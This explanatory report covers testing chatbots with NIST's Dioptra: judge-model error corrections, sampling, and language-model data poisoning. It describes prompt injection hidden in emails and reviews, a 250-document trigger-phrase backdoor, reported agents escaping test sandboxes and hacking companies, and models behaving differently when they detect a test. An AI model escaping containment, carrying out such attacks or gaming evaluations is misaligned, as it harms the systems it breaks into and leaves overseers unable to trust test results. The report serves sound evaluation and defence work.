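| Query | The prompts, the model's version, the shop's standing instructions, the number of replies per prompt | Every reply with its date and model version, saved as an artifact |
| Judge | The replies and a set of scoring rules | A verdict on each reply, saved as an artifact |
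| Pick replies | The verdicts | A list of replies for a person to read |
| Score | The verdicts and the person's own labels | Attack success rate and share of ordinary questions answered properly, saved as metrics |

The middle of the task graph might look like this:

```yaml
replies:
  query_model:
    prompts: $prompts
    model: $model_version
    attempts: $replies_per_prompt
verdicts:
  judge_replies:
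    replies: $replies
    rules: $scoring_rules
```

The score task belongs in a second entrypoint because a person may take days to read the replies, and a waiting task would occupy a worker the whole time.

The tester should have the query task return a single table with a row for each reply. According to NIST's reference page for plugins, when a task returns several values, Dioptra matches them in order to the outputs the user has registered and discards any left over. If the task returned the replies and then the model's version, but the tester had registered only the replies, Dioptra would discard the version.

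Vendors usually require a secret key with each request. The key shouldn't be a job parameter, because Dioptra stores parameters where every user of the installation can read them. A tester can put it in the worker's settings instead, but other people's plugins on that worker could still read it, so the key should also have a low spending limit.

An open-weight model doesn't require an API key, but it needs a lot of memory. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes and fits on one good GPU. A model with 70 billion needs 140 gigabytes, and some open-weight models have a trillion parameters. Loading such a large model for each job makes little sense, so the tester can keep it running on a separate server and have the query task send prompts there. Dioptra's part of the test then needs only an ordinary CPU worker, but the tester has to record the server's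 software and settings herself.

### What NIST supplies and what the user writes

NIST supplies the queue, records, type checks and web interface, but the tester has to write or import all five tasks, the prompts and the scoring rules.

The closest thing to a language example in NIST's documentation is in the guide to custom workers, where NIST installs the TextAttack package on an example worker called "My NLP Worker" (NLP stands for natural language processing). TextAttack mostly changes words in a text to fool models that classify it, for instance as a good or bad review, so it is mainly a tool for evasion attacks on predictive AI. The guide shows how to install the package but not how to run a test with it.

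Some company networks intercept encrypted traffic, and a worker on such a network needs the company's certificate to reach a hosted model. According to NIST's *Custom Worker Template Reference*, the template uses such certificates while it builds the container but leaves them out of the finished one. The tester's packages could therefore install correctly, but the worker would be unable to reach the vendor. The tester can fix this by editing the Dockerfile, which contains the instructions for building the container.

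No tutorial title in NIST's *Dioptra 1.1.0 documentation* mentions language models. The example experiments in NIST's overview of workflows test vision and audio models, and NIST's project description lists no language-model feature. A slide from NIST's June 2026 webinar lists five model architectures, from a shallow network to VGG16, all of which researchers use for images. The slide's lists end in dots, so they aren't complete, but the Dioptra part of the slides mentions no language-model plugin or plan for one.

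NIST might still add a plugin for testing chatbots. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence* page, the NCCoE is developing practical guidance "using a test platform like Dioptra". One project listed there uses a chatbot to study the benefits and vulnerabilities of generative AI. This work doesn't commit NIST to releasing a plugin, so a team that needs to test a chatbot this year should expect to write its own.

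### From labels to text

A picture of a 3 has one correct label, but there could be hundreds of good replies to a question about a late parcel, and hundreds of bad ones. The shop's tester therefore has to decide beforehand whether the attack succeeds only when the chatbot gives a full address, or also when it confirms that a certain person is a customer. Two testers with different rules could get very different success rates from the same replies.

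She should also report the share of ordinary questions that the chatbot answers properly, as an equivalent of clean accuracy, because a chatbot that refuses every request has an attack success rate of 0% but is useless.

The perturbation budget is harder to replace. For pictures, a limit on how much each pixel can change roughly matches what a person would notice. In text, changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, while rewriting the whole sentence can preserve it. The attacker also has no reason to make a prompt look normal if no person will see it. Testers haven't agreed on a common budget for text, but they can limit the number of attempts instead, for example to 100 conversations of 20 messages each, and report whether the attacker has read the shop's standing instructions. Scores measured under different limits aren't comparable.

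The limits should also cover where the attacker can put text. The webinar slides advise testers to ask what components an AI system depends on. If the chatbot reads customers' emails and product reviews, an attacker can hide instructions in those without ever talking to the chatbot.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can fail nine times and work the tenth. Suppose the shop compares two chatbots, using 100 attack prompts and 20 replies to each. Both reveal an order in 100 of the 2,000 replies, or 5%. With the first chatbot, five prompts work every time and the other 95 never do. With the second, every prompt works about one time in twenty. An attacker who picks a prompt at random and sends it 20 times will succeed against the first chatbot 5% of the time, and against the second

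1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

of the time. With only one reply per prompt, the tester would have given both chatbots about the same score and missed the difference.

The two sets of replies also provide different amounts of evidence. The second chatbot's 2,000 replies are independent, so the margin of error is about 1 percentage point. For the first chatbot, 19 of the 20 replies to each prompt add no information, so the margin is about 4 points, the same as for 100 replies. A program that treats every reply as independent will report a margin of 1 point for both.

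Many models have a temperature setting that controls this randomness. Setting it to zero makes the test easier to repeat, but it could hide the second chatbot's weakness from the shop, whose customers would use the normal setting.

A vendor may change a hosted model during a test. The tester can catch some changes by sending the same 200 ordinary questions at the beginning, an hour later and at the end. The first two sets of replies show how much the replies normally vary. If the last set differs from them by much more, the tester should treat the earlier and later replies as coming from two different models.

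### How a judge's errors change the score

A person would need about 67 hours to read 2,000 replies at two minutes each. Testers therefore often use another language model to judge the replies, but that model also makes mistakes.

Suppose the attack truly succeeds in 5% of the 2,000 replies. The judge catches 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it | Total |
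|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Attack failed | 95 | 1,805 | 1,900 |
| Total | 185 | 1,815 | 2,000 |

The judge flags 185 of the 2,000 replies as successes, a rate of 9.25%. This is nearly double the true rate, even though the judge classifies almost 95% of the replies correctly. More than half of the flagged replies are harmless because failures outnumber successes 19 to 1, so even a small error rate among the failures produces many wrong flags.

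The same errors make improvements look smaller. If the shop rewrites the chatbot's instructions and the true rate falls from 5% to 1%, an 80% reduction, the reported rate falls from 9.25% to 5.85%, a reduction of about 37%. The reported rate would be 5% even if the chatbot never revealed an order.

A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them. With p for the true success rate, s for the share of successes that the judge catches and f for the share of failures that it wrongly flags,

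reported rate = s × p + f × (1 − p),

which rearranges to

p = (reported rate − f) / (s − f).

Here that gives (9.25% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 5%. But the correction depends on an accurate estimate of f. If the tester estimated f at 7%, she would calculate a true rate of 2.7%.

A judge can also rank two chatbots in the wrong order. Chatbot B's true rate is 8%, worse than chatbot A's 5%, but B writes short, plain refusals, and the judge wrongly flags only 1% of its harmless replies. The reported rates are 8.1% for B and 9.25% for A, so the shop would buy the worse chatbot. The tester should therefore measure the judge's errors separately for each chatbot.

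Having people check the judge's verdicts is more reliable, and they don't have to read everything. They can read all 185 flagged replies, where they find the 90 real successes, and a random 300 of the 1,815 that the judge passed. If they find two missed successes among those 300, the tester can expect about 12 among the 1,815, which brings the total to 102 and the rate to 5.1%. With so few misses the estimate is rough, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 4.6% to 6.7%, but that range excludes the judge's 9.25%. The reading takes 16 hours, compared with 67 for all 2,000 replies.

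Those figures assume the readers make no mistakes. At least two people should read the same replies without seeing each other's labels or the judge's verdicts. If they often disagree about whether the chatbot revealed an order, the scoring rules are probably too vague for the judge as well.

A tester using Dioptra should save the model's replies and the judge's verdicts as separate artifacts. If the vendor of a hosted judge model updates it, the tester can run the new version on the old replies, and any change in the score must then come from the judge.

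### Poisoning a language model

With language models, the retraining that a poisoning test requires quickly goes beyond anything a Dioptra installation is likely to manage.

For the October 2025 paper *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data to make the models produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. About 250 documents were enough at every size, but 100 didn't work reliably.

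The largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up about 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. A Dioptra test of a language model should use the number of poisoned documents as a parameter, rather than the more natural choice of poison rate, which the bank used for its digits. A tester who found that 0.0035% was enough for the small model, and assumed that the large one needed the same share, would conclude that the attacker had to plant about 5,400 documents, when about 250 were enough.

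Souly and colleagues trained 72 models, made up of 24 combinations of model size, amount of data and number of poisoned documents, with three seeds each. Training a language model takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token, a word or piece of a word. The largest models had 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens, so each needed

6 × 13 billion × 260 billion ≈ 2 × 10²² calculations.

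A modern GPU that sustains 400 trillion calculations a second would take about 590 days to train one model. A server with four such GPUs would take almost five months, and about two and a half years to train three poisoned models and three clean ones for comparison. In practice, the training would run on a large cluster with its own scheduling software, and Dioptra could at most start the runs and keep the records.

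Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a small set of examples, takes much less computing power than training one from scratch. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning. If the shop fine-tunes an open-weight model on old customer chats, it could use Dioptra to poison copies of that data and fine-tune the model on each copy in a few hours on one GPU. This would also be the more useful test for the shop, since customers write half of every chat and an attacker could be one of them.

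The study leaves open how worried the developer of a frontier model should be. The gibberish backdoor is simple, and a more useful one might need more documents or might not survive later training. The largest model tested was also small compared with the models companies now sell. An attacker would still have to get the documents past the developer's filters.

### Questions that an attack test doesn't answer

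The shop's test measures how often one kind of attack achieves one aim. Governments and developers have other questions about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and in most of these tests software like Dioptra would do the easy part:

| Question | What Dioptra could host | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Could the model help someone cause serious harm? | Sending questions, saving and scoring replies | Secret questions, experts to write and grade them, a version of the model that doesn't refuse |
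| Do people misuse it in practice? | Attacks on the filter that screens requests | The developer's records of real use |
| What does it do when it can take actions? | Starting tasks, storing the record of each action | An isolated copy of the systems it acts on, people to review what it did |
| Does it behave differently when it appears to be in a test? | The same task with and without signs of a test | Access to the model's reasoning, records of its behaviour in real use |

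DualChem tests chemistry knowledge that could be used for good or harm, and it shows how much of the first kind of test is done outside the software. The data company Scale AI developed it with NIST's AI centre. Experts curated its 600 questions and evaluators at PhD level reviewed them, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the questions. The models were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached roughly 67%. They usually answered even the questions they classed as potentially dangerous.

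A Dioptra plugin could send 600 questions to 30 models in an afternoon, but it couldn't supply the questions or the chemists. Scale AI keeps the questions secret because developers might otherwise train on them, so such a test would need its own Dioptra installation.

Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, while measured capability is a lower bound, since better prompts, extra tools or further training might raise it. In both cases, a weak test makes the model look safer than it is. A model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it, so testers ask developers for a version without refusals.

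To measure how much a model helps a person, researchers need to compare people who have the model with people who don't, because the model's score on questions doesn't measure this. Suppose 40 novices attempt a harmless laboratory task with a chatbot and 40 attempt it with only a search engine. If 12 in the first group succeed and 8 in the second, the difference is 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of 19 points. The researchers would need several hundred people to confirm an effect of that size, and nearly all the work would happen in a laboratory.

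Whether people misuse a model depends on how many try, whether the developer notices and how it responds, and only the developer has records of this. But Dioptra is well suited to testing the filters that developers often put in front of a model to classify each request as acceptable or not. Such a filter is predictive AI, so a tester can measure how many harmful requests an attack gets past the filter and how many ordinary requests the filter blocks.

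An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by running programs, sending emails or issuing refunds. Small error rates add up over many actions. If each action has an independent 1% chance of being something the user wouldn't want, 39% of tasks with 50 actions will include at least one such action. A tester who scores single replies will miss this. The tester has to let the agent finish whole tasks and then examine what it changed. For an agent that issues refunds, this requires a copy of the order database that can be reset after every run.

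The agent shouldn't run inside a Dioptra worker. A worker connects to the installation's storage, database and REST API, so an agent that can run commands there might reach other people's models and test records. It is safer to put the agent on an isolated machine, where a Dioptra job can send it tasks and collect the logs. This is a real risk with strong models. Reuters reported in August 2026 that an OpenAI agent had escaped a testing environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face, and that Anthropic's models had broken into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) gives both cases as background to new government tests.

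The last question in the table does not apply to a digit classifier, which processes a test picture like any other. A language model can detect signs that it is in a test, such as a company with an invented name or a temptation that is too convenient, and may behave differently as a result. Suppose that in 480 of 500 test scenarios, a model writes in its reasoning that it might be in a test.

That would make it hard to tell whether the model behaved better because of it, since there are only 20 scenarios in which the model didn't raise the possibility. Even if the model behaved well in all 20, its true rate of bad behaviour in such cases could still be as high as 14%. Those 20 scenarios may also differ from the others in some way that matters.

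In Dioptra, a tester could use a job parameter to vary how many signs of a test the model sees, running the same tasks with many, few and none. If the model behaves worse with fewer signs, this suggests that its better behaviour depended on them. If it behaves the same, the tester can't be sure that she removed every sign, and the model may not write down everything that affects its answer. Rerunning the test doesn't resolve this, because a model that recognises the test every time will produce the same reassuring score. The model's developer can also read its full reasoning, look for related activity inside the network and compare the test with real use.

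### How the US government tests these models now

The US government has several programmes that concern such models, and no published account says that any of them uses Dioptra.

NIST (2026) announced the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) on 27 July. Dioptra's users bring the data, the model and the test, whereas in AITE outside organisations submit either a model or a dataset with a task. NIST then runs the models on data their developers have never seen. This is meant to prevent a model from scoring well because the test was in its training data. NIST says it will publish the scores with measures of uncertainty.

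The first three tasks use vision-language models, which take in pictures as well as text. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page lists their subjects as quantum science, genomics and public safety. They measure how well a model does a job when no one is attacking it. According to the road map by NIST (2026), the programme started with those three tests and results from a single model, and the first of its four phases will admit only a "very limited number" of further tests and models. NIST eventually wants hundreds. For now, NIST's *FAQs* warn readers not to expect a model to do similarly well on new data and tasks.

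AITE would be of little use to the shop unless it gave NIST a task of its own. NIST has also drafted advice for organisations that want to build their own evaluations. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a four-stage method called TEVV-Athlon, in which an organisation tests an AI system using events and tools chosen to suit its aims. Dioptra could be one of those tools. The comment period for the draft ended on 6 October.

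DualChem came out of Scale's work with NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Scale and the center have had a joint research agreement since February 2025, and the government chose chemistry as the first subject. According to FedScoop, Scale's head of policy said the company could build similar tests in any field the government cares about.

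Much less is known about the government's tests of hacking ability. President Trump ordered the voluntary tests in June 2026, and on 3 August a White House official said the details were final. The official didn't immediately tell Rozen which metrics the government would use or how it would report the results. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House still hadn't published the framework. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the administration that month. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration then declined to hand over key documents.

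There may be good reasons for the secrecy, since a developer could prepare its model for a published test. But outsiders can't tell what a pass means, whether the testers had a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, or how hard they tried to bring out its abilities. Nothing suggests that the testers use Dioptra, but outsiders can't rule it out.

The November 2026 draft taxonomy is the most useful of these efforts for people who write their own tests in Dioptra, although it is a reference document and does not test any models. Oprea and Vassilev, who also worked on the 2023 and 2025 editions, prepared it with three co-authors, including one from the UK AI Security Institute. NIST says it focuses on attacks on "Agentic SI Systems" and defenses against them. SI stands for super intelligence, which NIST now uses in place of AI. The draft's keywords include "chatbot" and "large language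 model".

The draft has a new index of attacks on agents. Before writing any prompts, the shop's tester could mark the attacks in it that are possible against a chatbot that reads emails and looks up orders. She would then have to write the Python for each attack herself. NIST is accepting comments on the draft until 18 December 2026, and some categories may change after that.
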